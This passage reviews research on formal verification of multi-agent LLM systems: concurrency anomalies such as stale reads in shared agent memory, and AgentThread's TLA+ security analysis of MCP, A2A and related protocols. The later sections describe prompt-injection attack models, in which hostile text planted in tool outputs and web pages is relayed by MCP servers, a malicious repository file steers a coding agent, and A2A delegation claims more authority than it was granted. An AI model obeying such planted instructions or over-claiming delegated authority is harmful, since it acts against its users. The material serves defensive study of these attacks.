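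The results also depend on the choice of LLMs. Claude Opus 4.6 designed all the protocols, and small models carried them out. Verified protocols and monitoring helped GPT-5 nano more than GPT-5 mini, so the benefit may shrink with LLMs that follow long instructions more reliably. It's unlikely to disappear immediately, because GPT-5.2 agents often deadlocked in the dining philosophers test, although they had no protocol to follow.

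*TraceFix* won a best paper award at the ACM CAIS conference in 2026, but no independent group appears to have repeated its experiments by October. The only known later use is a student project at COSMOS Lab, which aimed to add the checker to software for smart cities. One student deliberately broke a rule about channels in a PlusCal script, and TLC caught the error. This confirms that people outside the original team can run the checker, but the run-time results still come only from that team's simulations.

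## Agents that share memory: detecting and preventing stale reads

TraceFix ensures that two agents never hold the same lock, but an agent can still act on something it read before another agent changed it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint from June, formalizes this fault and three related ones. Agents in Khan's model share a memory of cells, each holding one value. An agent reads some cells, generates its output and then writes. Reading and writing take milliseconds, but generation can take seconds or minutes (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Position*), and during that time other agents can change the cells the first agent read.

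### A booking for the old date

Suppose a team's shared memory gives the date of a meeting as 14 June. A booking agent reads the date and starts comparing hotels. Meanwhile, a scheduling agent moves the meeting by a week.

| Time | Booking agent | Scheduling agent | Date in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads 14 June | | 14 June |
| 1 | Still generating | Writes 21 June | 21 June |
| 2 | Records a booking for 14 June | | 21 June |

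Khan calls this stale generation. Let rᵢ be the time at which operation i reads and wᵢ the time at which it writes. Stale generation occurs if different agents carry out operations i and j, and there is a cell c that i reads and j writes, such that

rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ and readᵢ(c) ≠ writtenⱼ(c)

In the example, 0 < 1 < 2, and 14 June is not 21 June. The booking agent doesn't have to write to the date cell. If it does, it overwrites the other agent's change, which is the lost update from the budget-sheet example.

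The condition can also be true when no harm results. If the scheduling agent changes the date to 21 June and then back to 14 June while the booking agent is generating, the booking is correct, but the temporary change still satisfies the formula.

### Why separate locks don't help

A natural precaution is to lock each cell whenever an agent uses it:

1. The booking agent locks the date, reads 14 June and releases the lock.
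2. The scheduling agent locks the date, writes 21 June and releases the lock.
3. The booking agent locks the booking record, writes 14 June and releases the lock.

This run would pass TraceFix's mutual exclusion check, because no two agents ever hold the same lock at the same time. The locks protect only the read and the write, and the date changes between them. Making every read return the latest value wouldn't help, because 14 June was the latest value when it was read. Khan proves that a run can avoid stale generation only if, for every operation, either the cells it read stay locked until it writes or nobody changes their values in the meantime.

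Databases offer two ways to prevent writes based on stale reads. Under locking, an agent locks the values it reads and holds the locks until it writes. Under snapshot isolation, agents work without locks, and the runtime (the software that manages their memory) checks just before each write whether the values the agent read have changed. If they have, it aborts the operation and the agent has to start again.

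Snapshot isolation works well for the hotel booking. The check finds the new date, and the agent starts again and books the right week. Locking is less useful here because the scheduling agent can't change the date until the booking agent has finished, by which time the booking is for 14 June. If the change then goes through, the memory ends up as it did in the faulty run. Khan's locking runtime drops an operation that can't get its lock, so unless the scheduling agent tries again, the memory also keeps the old date. Locking guarantees only that the date was current when the agent recorded the booking, so someone still has to notice the change and rebook.

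Locking leaves the result unchanged because the faulty run already matches one in which the agents take turns, with the booking first. Database researchers call such a run serialisable. Other stale reads lead to results that no order of turns could produce. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured one on a live cluster of servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software, while Agent B had to set up a test copy of one of those services. A listed the services before the copy existed, and B read the version before A repaired it. Within about eight seconds, the cluster had a new copy of the faulty software that neither agent would fix. Either order of turns would have avoided this, because B would have copied the repaired version if A had gone first, and A would have found and repaired the copy if B had gone first.

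A runtime that checks for stale generation could stop this run, but only if it treats A's list of services as a cell and B's new copy as a change to that cell.

### Phantom tools, causal cascades and reordered effects

The other three anomalies in Khan's model concern the tools an agent can call, the operations it relies on and the order of its effects.

A phantom tool is one that disappears after an agent plans to use it but before the agent calls it. For example, an agent sees a rail-booking tool in its list of available tools and plans to use it. An administrator removes the tool while the LLM is generating, and the agent then tries to call it anyway.

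A causal cascade occurs when the runtime aborts an operation but keeps another that relied on it. Suppose one agent records a traveler's hotel booking, and a second reads the address and orders a taxi there. If the runtime aborts the booking but not the taxi order, the taxi will go to a hotel where the traveler has no room.

Tool-effect reordering means that an agent's operations take effect in a different order from the one in which it issued them. For example, an agent might book a new flight before cancelling the old one so that the traveller always has a seat. If the cancellation takes effect first and the new flight is full, the traveller has no flight.

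Khan states all four anomalies in TLA+, and for each one TLC finds a run with at most two agents, two cells and four operations that exhibits it. The small limits don't weaken this result, because two agents that can produce a fault can still produce it when idle agents join them.

### Levels L0 to L4

Khan arranges the anomalies in a chain of guarantees, and each level keeps the protections of the levels below it.

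| Level | Newly excluded | Method |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | None |
| L1 | Stale generation | Hold locks until the write, or check before writing that the values read are unchanged |
| L2 | Causal cascade | Record which operations each one relied on, and abort those that relied on an aborted operation |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Release effects in the order the agent issued them |
| L4 | Phantom tool | Check that the planned tool is still available and unchanged, or keep the version the agent saw |

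The order is partly subjective. Four anomalies could be added in 24 orders, and a system may exclude any combination of them. Khan informally reads *SagaLLM*, an existing system for agent transactions, as preventing causal cascades but not stale generation, so it has no place on the chain.

The guarantees are also weaker for actions outside shared memory. They depend on a model in which all of an operation's writes to memory appear at once and an aborted operation writes nothing. But a payment or an email takes effect as soon as the agent sends it. If the booking agent pays the hotel before the check, aborting the operation won't return the money. Developers therefore need to run the check before the payment, and even then the date could change between the two.

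L3 has a similar difficulty. One of its proofs covers a runtime that runs tools at the same time and holds back each effect until the earlier effects are ready. This works only if a tool can finish its work without making the result visible. A tool that sends emails can't do this, so the runtime has to wait for each call to finish before starting the next.

### What the Verus proofs cover

Verus is a tool for proving that Rust programs meet a mathematical specification. Khan uses it first on the detectors, which read the log of a finished run and report anomalies. The proofs show that a detector reports an anomaly exactly when the logged operations satisfy the anomaly's formal definition, so it has no false alarms or misses relative to that definition.

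Ordinary logs don't record which operations the runtime aborted, so the detector for causal cascades looks for an agent that read a value no logged write had produced. This catches every cascade that leaves a trace in the log, but it also flags harmless reads of values that were in memory before logging began.

Khan then links the runtimes to their models by forward simulation, which matches every step of the program to a step in the model. *Containment Verification* uses the same method for PocketFlow. A separate proof shows that the model never allows stale generation, so the program can't either. The most important decision is whether a write under snapshot isolation may proceed, and the runtime makes it by calling the function that Khan verified, not a handwritten copy that could differ. The code that prepares the function's input remains unverified.

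These proofs treat operations one at a time, but the real program has several threads. To apply the proofs to that program, Khan assumes that Rust's standard lock works as documented. This is a modest assumption about a widely used component, and future work could remove it, since Verus has a guide to verifying multi-threaded code, including locks.

The preprint counts 274 proof obligations, the individual statements that Verus had to check. The number says little about how strong the guarantees are, because some obligations follow almost directly from a definition. More useful is how far Khan tested each level:

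| Level | What exists | How Khan tested it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 and L1 | Running Rust code, with the L1 protections proved to match their models | Live LLM agents on three workloads |
| L2 | A model and a runnable version proved to follow it | Engineered sequences, plus sessions with three LLMs |
| L3 and L4 | Models and runnable versions with proofs | Engineered schedules only |

Khan describes the L0 and L1 runtimes as deployed, but they belong to a reference library built for the research, and the preprint reports no outside service that uses them. For L2 to L4, Khan ran the engineered tests on companion programs that follow the same rules as the verified versions. Each anomaly appeared in all 1,000 trials without protection and in none with it. Because the schedules were designed to cause the anomaly every time, the results show that the protections work when needed, but not how often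 they are needed.

The code and proofs are public, but no outside group appears to have rerun them by October 2026. *S-Bus* (2026) covers similar material, but it is Khan's own earlier work. A rerun would confirm that the proofs follow from the definitions, but testing whether the definitions describe real agent systems well would take experiments.

### A live test of L2

In each L2 session, a planner wrote a plan for handling an ambiguous support ticket, an executor read the plan and recorded a result, and a supervisor decided whether to retract the plan. Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three LLMs and replayed the sessions' content with and without protection. The supervisor retracted 120 of the 600 plans: none with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5 percent with GPT-4o mini and 44.5 percent with Llama 3.2.

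Without protection, the executor's result remained in all 120 sessions with a retracted plan, and L2 removed it in every one. This was bound to happen, because the executor always read the plan and L2 always removes results that depend on a retracted plan. The sessions are better evidence of how much work L2 discards, which was a fifth of all the executors' results and nearly half with Llama 3.2.

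### How often agents wrote from stale values

Khan measured stale generation in three workloads, running 100 sessions of each with GPT-4o agents built in AutoGen. A repeat of the experiment compared an unprotected runtime with the two protected ones.

| Workload | First run, unprotected | Repeat, unprotected | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
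| Triage | 35% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| Edit and review | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Khan designed two of these workloads as extremes. In the editing task, both agents read the document before either writes, so stale generation is certain. In the planning task, the executor starts only after the planner has finished, so stale generation should never occur. The one case that did occur there was probably an agent rereading a cell when it wasn't supposed to, though Khan didn't investigate.

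The triage workflow is more informative. A reporter writes a ticket, a triager reads it and sets a priority, and an engineer reads both and writes a solution. The agents' steps overlap only sometimes, depending on the order in which the LLM calls its tools. But the 35 percent rate comes from one small workflow that Khan wrote, and the rate would change with the timing.

The 3 percent under snapshot isolation comes from a known gap in the method, which checks only operations that write to memory. In three sessions, the triager read an old ticket and passed its decision to the next agent without writing to memory, so the runtime checked nothing. A stricter version, serialisable snapshot isolation, checks these operations too.

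Two further tests suggest that stale generation depends mainly on whether agents edit a common memory. Khan built six scenarios from published LangGraph and AutoGen examples. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. Khan also ran the detector on MAST, a public collection of logs from multi-agent systems. Khan could convert 600 of the logs but not another 642. The detector found no cases in the converted logs, but few of them had agents reading and writing shared memory.

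Yang and colleagues argue that many coordination failures are really concurrency faults. They attribute the MAST collection's "inter-agent misalignment" category, 36.9 percent of failures, to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan's test on MAST suggests that most of these failures have other causes, and it is more direct evidence because it checks for the faults themselves. The result is not conclusive, however, because half the logs remain unread.

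### What prevention costs

Khan found that preventing stale reads on the three workloads was less expensive than researchers have often expected. They expected a high cost because an LLM has to generate its output again each time a runtime aborts its work. With GPT-4o, the average cost per session under snapshot isolation was about the same as with no protection, although a more sensitive comparison showed an increase of about 8 percent in tokens on the planning task. Locking also added little cost on two workloads, but on triage it raised the cost by 62 percent, from $3.23 to $5.21 per thousand sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the increase on triage was 124 percent.

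These results may make snapshot isolation look better than it is. Khan calls it serialisable snapshot isolation in the cost analysis but says elsewhere that the experiment didn't implement that stricter version. The remaining 3 percent of stale sessions confirms this, so the figures are for the weaker version, which has the gap. In the editing task, both protections also discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session, so the team got less work for the same cost.

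When agents compete more, costs rise predictably. Khan had between 2 and 16 agents compete for shared cells, using GPT-4o mini, and fitted the extra tokens as

extra cost ≈ 108% × share of operations aborted

Token use rises by about 11 percent when the runtime aborts one operation in ten, and by 54 percent when it aborts half. Each abort adds roughly one repeated generation, so a developer can estimate how many extra tokens snapshot isolation will use by measuring how often agents' operations conflict.

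Results look worse for longer tasks. Lyu and colleagues tested ten workloads with heavy competition, in which agents read widely and worked for minutes. Checking for conflicts at the end and restarting after one used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after another, and took slightly longer. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial and saved almost no time. Without coordination, only 13 percent of trials produced a correct result.

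Their alternative is to tell an agent what has changed and let it repair only the affected steps. Compared with running agents in turn, this was 1.4 times as fast and came within 5 percent on correctness, but used 15 percent more tokens. The guarantee is weaker because it assumes the LLM recognises which changes matter. With a cheap LLM, agents misjudged this in 5 percent of trials.

### The faults in deer-flow and LangGraph

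Khan also looked for these faults in software already in use. In deer-flow, an agent project from ByteDance, users saw a to-do list while the agent was working, but the list disappeared when the run ended. The project stores the list in LangGraph's shared state, where by default each new write replaces the previous value. A later step sent an update with an empty to-do field, and LangGraph erased the list without reporting an error.

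Khan reproduced the fault in LangGraph without an LLM. Two to-do items disappeared under the default rule, but not when Khan added deer-flow's proposed fix, a reducer (a function that combines old and new values). In deer-flow itself, the fix conflicted with a LangChain component that defined the same list differently, and removing the fix brought the original fault back.

Khan proves that a reducer which appends every contribution never loses one. This rules out lost updates, but calling it a move from L0 to L1, as Khan does, overstates the result. An agent can still read an old date and append a booking based on it, and the reducer will keep that booking. Khan says as much when discussing related work, noting that such reducers don't prevent stale generation.

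Letta, a system that gives agents lasting memory, also lost updates. When four agents added to the same memory block at once, 18 of 24 additions disappeared. But Letta gives each agent the current memory before every generation step, which prevents stale generation from persisting. Khan found no existing framework that leaves agents exposed to stale generation, the model's central anomaly, across a long generation, so it is still better documented in experiments than in ordinary use.

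In the LangGraph case, tool calls can take effect out of order because ToolNode, LangGraph's standard component for running tools, starts all the calls from one LLM turn at the same time. Khan asked LLMs to prepare a database in five steps, from creating it to sending it live traffic. The call to send traffic was the quickest, so the test system sent traffic to a database that didn't exist yet.

The fault occurred only when an LLM requested several steps in one turn. GPT-4o mini did this in all 30 trials, and the steps took effect out of order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 did it in 3 of 30 trials, and the steps took effect out of order in 2 of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one step at a time. LangGraph lists results in the order the LLM requested them, so the transcript showed the intended order in every case, and a developer reading it would not see the fault.

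Running the calls one after another removed the fault in all 33 turns that contained several calls. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the rates don't carry over to real systems, but the same mechanism exists there because ToolNode starts the calls together. Fixing the fault in the runtime is also safer than relying on the LLM's usual behavior, which can change with the next version.

### If the same input can give different outputs

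Khan's model treats an LLM's output as determined by its input. One objection is that real LLMs often give different answers to the same prompt. If the booking agent might have chosen another hotel anyway, we can't say the old date caused its choice, and an anomaly in the log may not mean that anything went wrong.

Khan replies that the proofs don't use this assumption. The TLA+ model lets an agent write any value, much as other models treat the LLM as a free choice. The detector uses the log to check whether one agent changed a cell between another agent's read and write, which doesn't depend on how the LLM chose its words. To prevent stale reads, a runtime can lock a cell or compare its values without predicting what the LLM will write.

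The assumption that inputs determine outputs matters only for claims about what would have happened otherwise, and it supports only some of them. Under this assumption, an agent that read the current values would write the same thing if it ran again, but an agent that read old values might also have written the same thing with new ones. For example, a hotel search may give the same answer for the old week and the new one.

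Khan therefore measured how often the difference mattered, by giving agents the same prompt with the old value and then the new one. In a controlled task with three priority levels, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In logs from the earlier workloads, the result depended on the agent's job:

| Agent | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer | 18 of 33 |
| Editor | 0 of 100 |

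The reviewer had to assess the document it read, while the editor wrote its text without relying on what was there. So stale generation occurred in every editing session, but most cases were harmless. An LLM judged whether the free-text decisions had changed, and a person who checked 60 of these judgments agreed with 59. All the cases from these logs involved a cell that was still empty when the agent read it, so the evidence about outdated values, like the old meeting date, comes only from the controlled task.

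### Current data and an outdated plan

Even L4 doesn't guarantee that agents act on current information. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, describe agents that read the latest requirement and still carry out a plan based on the previous one. In the travel example, it could happen like this:

1. A planner reads 14 June and writes "book a hotel for 14 June".
2. The scheduling agent changes the date to 21 June.
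3. The booking agent reads the plan and the new date.
4. The booking agent follows the plan and books 14 June.

None of the four anomalies occurs. The planner finished writing before the date changed, and nothing changed between the booking agent's read and its write. The runtime didn't abort any operation, every tool was available, and there was only one booking to make. To catch the mistake, the runtime would have to record that the plan depends on the date and mark the plan as stale when the date changes. L2 records which operations each operation relied on, but it uses that record only when the runtime aborts one of them. The planner's operation was valid when it finished, so the runtime had no reason to abort it.

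## AgentThread: checking five agent protocols and their software

A team can repair the locks and shared memory in its own system, but it has far less control over the public protocols its agents use, and a gap in one of those protocols can affect every system that relies on it. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) is an early attempt to specify what systems built on MCP and A2A should guarantee. One of its two models covers a host agent that splits a user's request into sub-tasks and gives them to other agents or tools. The other follows a single sub-task from its creation until it succeeds, fails permanently or the user cancels it.

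Allegrini and colleagues state 30 properties of these models in temporal logic. For example, a sub-task may start only after every sub-task it depends on has finished, and every call to an A2A agent must eventually get a response. They argue in prose that the properties would stop certain attacks, but they report no run of a model checker and leave the search for violations to future work.

Some of the formulas need more work before anyone can rely on them. One property is meant to ensure that the host agent can always still reach a reply. Its formula, EF reply in the logic CTL, requires only that some path from the start leads to a reply, so a system that gets permanently stuck on another path still satisfies it. The formula AG EF reply would match the intended meaning, because it requires such a path from every reachable state.

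Two of the sub-task properties may also conflict. One requires every sub-task in the "dispatching" state to start eventually, and the other requires a cancelled sub-task to stay cancelled. If a user can cancel a sub-task during dispatch, no system can satisfy both properties, and a model checker would find the conflict quickly.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, published in June 2026 by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, checks agent protocols with a framework called AgentThread. The framework turns protocol documents into TLA+ models and searches them with TLC. Where it can, it then replays the counterexamples on a software development kit (SDK), the library developers use to implement a protocol.

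### Five protocols and five layers

AgentThread covers MCP, A2A and three less familiar protocols. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) focuses on proving an agent's identity. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) is another standard for messages between agents, and its project is now archived. The Agent Client Protocol, also abbreviated ACP, gives coding agents access to a developer's files.

The attacker in the models can intercept and forge messages. It can also plant instructions in web pages and tool outputs, claim abilities it doesn't have, and use delegation to gain more authority. Zheng and colleagues sort the defences into five layers:

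| Layer | What it covers | Example from a specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Message format | Whether messages are well formed and protected | ANP agents must encrypt messages |
| 2. Session lifecycle | How connections begin and end | MCP must reject unauthorised requests |
| 3. Identity and capability | Who a party is and what it may do | ANP agents must verify each other's identity |
| 4. Semantic operation control | Whether text can trigger actions the user didn't want | MCP should obtain the user's consent |
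| 5. Audit and accountability | Whether records show who did what | MCP should log security events |

Older protocols that let one program call functions in another already need the first three layers. The last two matter much more with agents, which are vulnerable to prompt injection.

The researchers derive 11 checks from these layers. One, fail-secure defaults, applies to all the layers and determines whether a system refuses an action when a safeguard is missing. Another concerns combinations of protocols.

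### From a sentence in the specification to a software test

According to Zheng and colleagues, the MCP specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, which means removing harmful content before passing them on. This rule goes through six steps:

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection | Researchers gather the specification, message schemas, examples and SDK code | People |
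| 2. Extraction | A clause record stores the rule's strength ("must"), the party it binds (the server) and a link to the source | Software with machine assistance, followed by automatic validation |
| 3. Typed records | Transition records describe the possible moves, and a property record describes what must hold | People and templates, followed by automatic validation |
| 4. Compilation | The records become TLA+ actions and invariants | Automatic |
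| 5. Search | TLC looks for a run that breaks each invariant | Automatic |
| 6. Replay | A program carries out the same run on the SDK | Automatic, using an adapter that people write |

If the sources disagree, the specification's rules take priority over schemas, schemas over code, and code over examples. If a rule has two possible meanings, the model includes both as branches, and TLC explores each.

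A much simplified model of the sanitising rule needs two variables. "Waiting" records whether a tool call is in progress, and "context" holds the text the LLM has received. A prime after a variable means its value in the next state.

```
CallTool      == ~waiting /\ waiting' = TRUE  /\ context' = context
GoodResult    == waiting  /\ waiting' = FALSE /\ context' = context \cup {"harmless"}
HostileResult == waiting  /\ waiting' = FALSE /\ context' = context \cup {"hostile"}
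```

The first two actions belong to the protocol, and the third belongs to the attacker. AgentThread separates these two kinds of action and adds another for accidents such as an expired login. The invariant is that "hostile" is never in the context. If the context starts empty with no call in progress, TLC finds a counterexample in two steps, CallTool and then HostileResult.

To replay this, the adapter translates each action into a real SDK call. HostileResult becomes a tool response containing a planted instruction. After each step, the program checks whether the invariant still holds. In the tests, five hostile texts passed through the MCP SDK unchanged.

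The weakest steps are extraction and writing the typed records. A validator rejects a clause if its source passage isn't in the document, which catches invented rules but not misread ones. AgentThread has categories for failures caused by a faulty model or an ambiguous text, but doesn't report how many it found or how accurate the extraction was.

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) also uses LLMs to turn protocol documents into state machines, and its results give some idea of how difficult this is. In a test on 14 protocols whose state machines were already known, the method recovered about 70 percent of the known transitions. Only 32 percent of the transitions it produced matched the reference diagrams, partly because those diagrams leave out details that the documents include.

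### Broken rules, ignored advice and missing controls

Internet standards use "must" for a requirement, "should" for strong advice and "may" for an option. AgentThread labels each check according to the text behind it:

- If the specification has a "must" and the check fails, the result is a protocol violation.
- If it has only a "should" or a best-practice note, the result is a recommendation gap.
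- If it has no such rule, but the researchers consider the control necessary, the result is a hardening or design gap.

Only the first is a violation. An A2A agent that keeps no audit log follows the A2A specification, however unwise the omission.

The full results cover 11 checks on five protocols. "Confirmed" means implementation tests support the finding, and "spec only" means the fault appears only in the specification or its model. A dash means the check doesn't apply or wasn't run.

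| Check | MCP | A2A | ANP | ACP | Agent Client Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message format | spec only | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Session lifecycle | spec only | pass | pass | pass | spec only |
| Identity | spec only | pass | pass | spec only | – |
| Proof of capabilities | confirmed | pass | – | spec only | – |
| Credentials and registries | confirmed | confirmed | spec only | confirmed | spec only |
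| Limits on delegation | – | confirmed | – | spec only | – |
| Content integrity | confirmed | – | – | spec only | spec only |
| User consent | confirmed | confirmed | spec only | confirmed | spec only |
| Audit | confirmed | confirmed | spec only | confirmed | spec only |
| Fail-secure defaults | spec only | spec only | spec only | spec only | spec only |
| Safe combination | spec only | spec only | spec only | – | – |

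Of the 55 cells, 35 are findings, 10 are passes and 10 don't apply. The tests confirmed 12 of the findings, and the other 23 are at specification level only. Zheng and colleagues highlight audit and credentials as gaps in all five protocols, but consent and fail-secure defaults also fail in all five.

The 12 confirmed findings include very few violations:

| Source of the requirement | Confirmed findings |
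|---|---|
| "Must" | MCP content integrity |
| "Should" or best practice | MCP credentials, consent and audit |
| The researchers' own checks | MCP proof of capabilities; A2A credentials, delegation, consent and audit |
| No individual label in the paper | ACP credentials, consent and audit |

The number of findings is a poor measure of how far a protocol's software departs from its specification. MCP has the most findings (ten), but it also has more written advice on consent and logging than A2A, where the same gaps count as missing controls.

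The Agent Client Protocol does not restrict where an agent can write files, and it makes asking the user for permission optional. A malicious file in a code repository could therefore cause a coding agent to change security settings outside the project. Zheng and colleagues consider this the most severe finding in a single protocol, but this table lists it only at specification level.

### Two counts that don't match

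A second table in the paper, which summarises the implementation tests, is inconsistent with the matrix. According to this table, tests confirm the consent and audit findings for ANP and six findings for the Agent Client Protocol. The matrix lists five of those six at specification level only and the sixth, proof of capabilities, as not applicable.

If the summary is right, the tests confirmed 20 of 36 findings. The paper's grades for its own evidence fit this higher count better, since they list a reproducible exploit for ANP and behavioural confirmation for the Agent Client Protocol. But these grades apply to whole protocols, so they can't show whether an individual cell is correct.

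The paper also doesn't match its findings to the invariants that TLC found violated, so we can't tell which findings have a counterexample from TLC and which come from reading the text. TLC checked 35 invariants on the five separate protocols and found violations of 24. If each finding needed its own violated invariant, 11 findings would have none. This may be because AgentThread can record a missing requirement as a finding without turning it into an invariant.

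### MCP credentials that outlive a session

TLC finds a run, with no attacker involved, in which an MCP session opens and closes but its credential stays valid. Someone who later obtains the credential could use it even though the user thinks the connection has ended.

Zheng and colleagues classify this as a recommendation gap because the specification recommends limiting how long credentials last but doesn't require revoking them. Many services deliberately keep credentials valid after a session ends so that users don't have to log in every time. A short expiry time would limit the damage but would still fail a check that requires revocation when the session closes.

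The finding also depends on the protocol version. AgentThread checked the MCP specification of November 2025 and SDK version 1.26.0. The July 2026 specification removed sessions, so the protocol no longer has a session-closing event. Developers still have to decide how long a credential should last, but the check would need a new definition of when the credential should end.

### A2A authority that grows when passed on

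Suppose a travel agent may read a user's calendar, and it delegates this permission to a hotel agent. The hotel agent then delegates to a taxi agent and claims that the permission includes changing the calendar. To prevent this, every delegation from agent i to agent j should satisfy

granted(i, j) ⊆ held(i)

which means that an agent can pass on only rights it already has. TLC finds a run that breaks this rule. One agent delegates a capability, and in an adversarial step the recipient passes on more than it received. The A2A specification sets no limit on the scope of delegation, so Zheng and colleagues count this as a missing control.

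Whether the taxi agent could change the calendar depends on the calendar service. If the service checks the permission itself and accepts only the original grant, the false claim has no effect. The danger is greatest when a service accepts any claim from the last agent in the chain without checking it.

Lotfi and colleagues found a closely related problem with carrying authority along a chain of agents in A2A 1.0.0, a stable version newer than the SDK version AgentThread tested (0.3.25). Each agent knows the identity only of the agent that called it, so a service at the end of the chain can't confirm who made the original request. A malicious agent in the middle can also collect credentials that others forward through it.

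Developers can add this protection themselves. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that checks inherited authority separately from the current caller's identity. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks in a synthetic four-party workflow. The result is encouraging, but the workflow had a fixed number of hops.

### MCP tool output that nobody sanitises

The finding on tool output is the clearest case of a broken "must", but the evidence against the SDK is weaker than it looks, because the rule applies to servers and the SDK is a library that server developers use. A developer could sanitise text before passing it to the SDK, so an SDK that leaves text unchanged doesn't necessarily break the rule.

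Zheng and colleagues ran a more direct test on actual servers, planting hostile text in material returned by three official MCP reference servers. The web page server relayed all five texts, and the SQLite and Git servers each relayed all three of theirs. Because these programs are servers, they do have a duty to sanitise.

It's less clear what they should have done. A server can strip out dangerous code, but a planted instruction may be an ordinary English sentence, and no known filter reliably catches them all. A server that fetches web pages also has to return their text to be useful. So if "sanitise" includes removing every instruction, the rule may be impossible to satisfy fully.

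The classification is also inconsistent. Under the paper's scheme, a failure that the specification forbids belongs to the implementation only, but the matrix records this one at both levels. This is probably because the attacker in the model controls the tool's response and can ignore the rule. If so, TLC's counterexample shows only that a malicious server can send malicious text, and the evidence of a violation comes from the tests.

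### What the 80 tests observed

The researchers ran 64 tests on the SDKs of the five protocols, 9 on combinations of protocols and 7 on the MCP reference servers. Some tests run the software and show that it reaches a bad state, such as when hostile text arrives unchanged. Others are inspections of the source code that found no function, field or data type that could enforce a rule.

An observed failure shows how the tested software behaves, but a missing function shows only that the SDK doesn't provide the control, which an application built on it may add. The paper says that the tests for each of the five SDKs include some observed behaviour, but doesn't say how many of the 64 tests do. A layer outside the tested code can also supply a control. For instance, MCP fails the fail-secure check in the model, but the HTTP transport layer compensates for this in practice.

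The tests of hostile text also stop before the LLM responds. They show that the text gets through, but they don't measure how likely an LLM is to obey it, which depends on the LLM and its instructions.

"Spec only" doesn't mean the software is sound, either. AgentThread's matrix has no confirmed fault in MCP's message format, but *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found several in the same version of the Python SDK. It compares the limits in MCP's published message schema with those the SDK enforces, and uses an LLM to look for breaches of the rules written in prose. For example, one field must contain a number from 0 to 1, but the SDK accepts 1001.

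Sun and colleagues confirmed 13 such gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, although both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official test suite. The gaps also appear in deployed software. The researchers sent two badly formed web addresses to 32 public servers, and every server accepted both.

*Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) reports a much larger number, 1,270 cases in which one of the ten official MCP SDKs doesn't implement a clause of the specification. Many of these don't affect security, so the total is a poor measure of how many attacks are possible.

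These two studies look for rules that software fails to follow, whereas AgentThread mostly finds rules that specifications lack. Both searches are necessary. An A2A SDK could follow its entire specification and still let delegated authority grow, and conformance testing would not reveal that gap.

Sun and colleagues tested the same MCP release as Zheng and colleagues, so their results don't show whether a later release is better. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated AgentThread's tests on a newer SDK. *AgentRFC*, the protocol-testing framework from the first section, isn't clearly a separate confirmation, because it uses the same sequence of typed records, TLA+ invariants and replays as AgentThread.

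### Choosing both the attack and the rule

Researchers who choose the attacker's moves and the properties to check can easily produce counterexamples. In the simplified MCP model, the invariant is that the context contains no hostile text, and the attacker's only move is to add some, so TLC is certain to find a violation. The A2A delegation check has the same structure, because the researchers wrote a rule that A2A doesn't contain and gave the attacker a step that breaks it.

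Zheng and colleagues label each finding with the source of its rule, so a reader who rejects the researchers' own rules can set those findings aside and still have at least 4 of the 12 confirmed ones. Replays also remove attacks that are possible only in the model. Some findings, such as the MCP credential that stays valid, don't require an attacker.

This reply is a good answer to the charge that AgentThread invents violations, but it does less to show that the missing controls matter. An SDK with no limit on delegation will always fail a test for one, whether or not any real deployment needs it. Justifying each control still requires an argument about the harm it would prevent.

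Lotfi and colleagues use stricter rules for what counts as a vulnerability in A2A. They accept one only if it defeats a security goal stated in the specification, and they assume that every party follows all the specification's recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard. This excludes gaps that exist only because someone ignored a recommendation.

They still found 11 vulnerabilities. In one, a client that knows the identifier of another client's conversation can add a task to it and receive answers based on the other client's data. The method relies on LLMs to examine the state machine, so unlike TLC, it doesn't search every run. People rejected 4 of the 15 distinct candidates that passed the automatic review. The reported F1 score of 84.6 percent implies perfect recall. This can only be recall among the candidates the LLMs proposed, since nobody knows how many vulnerabilities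 A2A has.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, guard against the problem differently. They study four protocols that agents use to pay for goods and services, and settle each property before running the checker. If a counterexample suggests a new property, they require support for it in the protocol's documents and check it in a separate run. They also add the smallest missing rule to the protocol and check that the property then holds.

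Of the 86 cases Zheng and colleagues report, 46 reproduced known problems or test examples and 40 were new. They report no repaired versions of the five protocols, though these would be fairly easy to add. A repaired version would show that the property is achievable and that the missing rule caused the failure. For A2A, the repair would be a condition that an agent can delegate only rights it holds.

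### What the small bounds leave open

TLC searched runs of up to 12 operations, with small limits on everything else. The MCP model allows three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and the A2A model allows four agents, three capabilities and eight messages. As with Khan's memory faults, these limits don't weaken the counterexamples.

The ten passes, however, hold only within these limits. Zheng and colleagues argue that larger limits would mostly add symmetrical versions of the same runs and aren't needed to show the faults they report. That argument supports the reported faults but can't show that the passes would hold under larger limits, and the researchers say that their results aren't proofs for systems of unlimited size.

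Tamarin, the tool that Jiang, Yu and colleagues use for payments, can prove a property for any number of simultaneous sessions, but its search may never finish.

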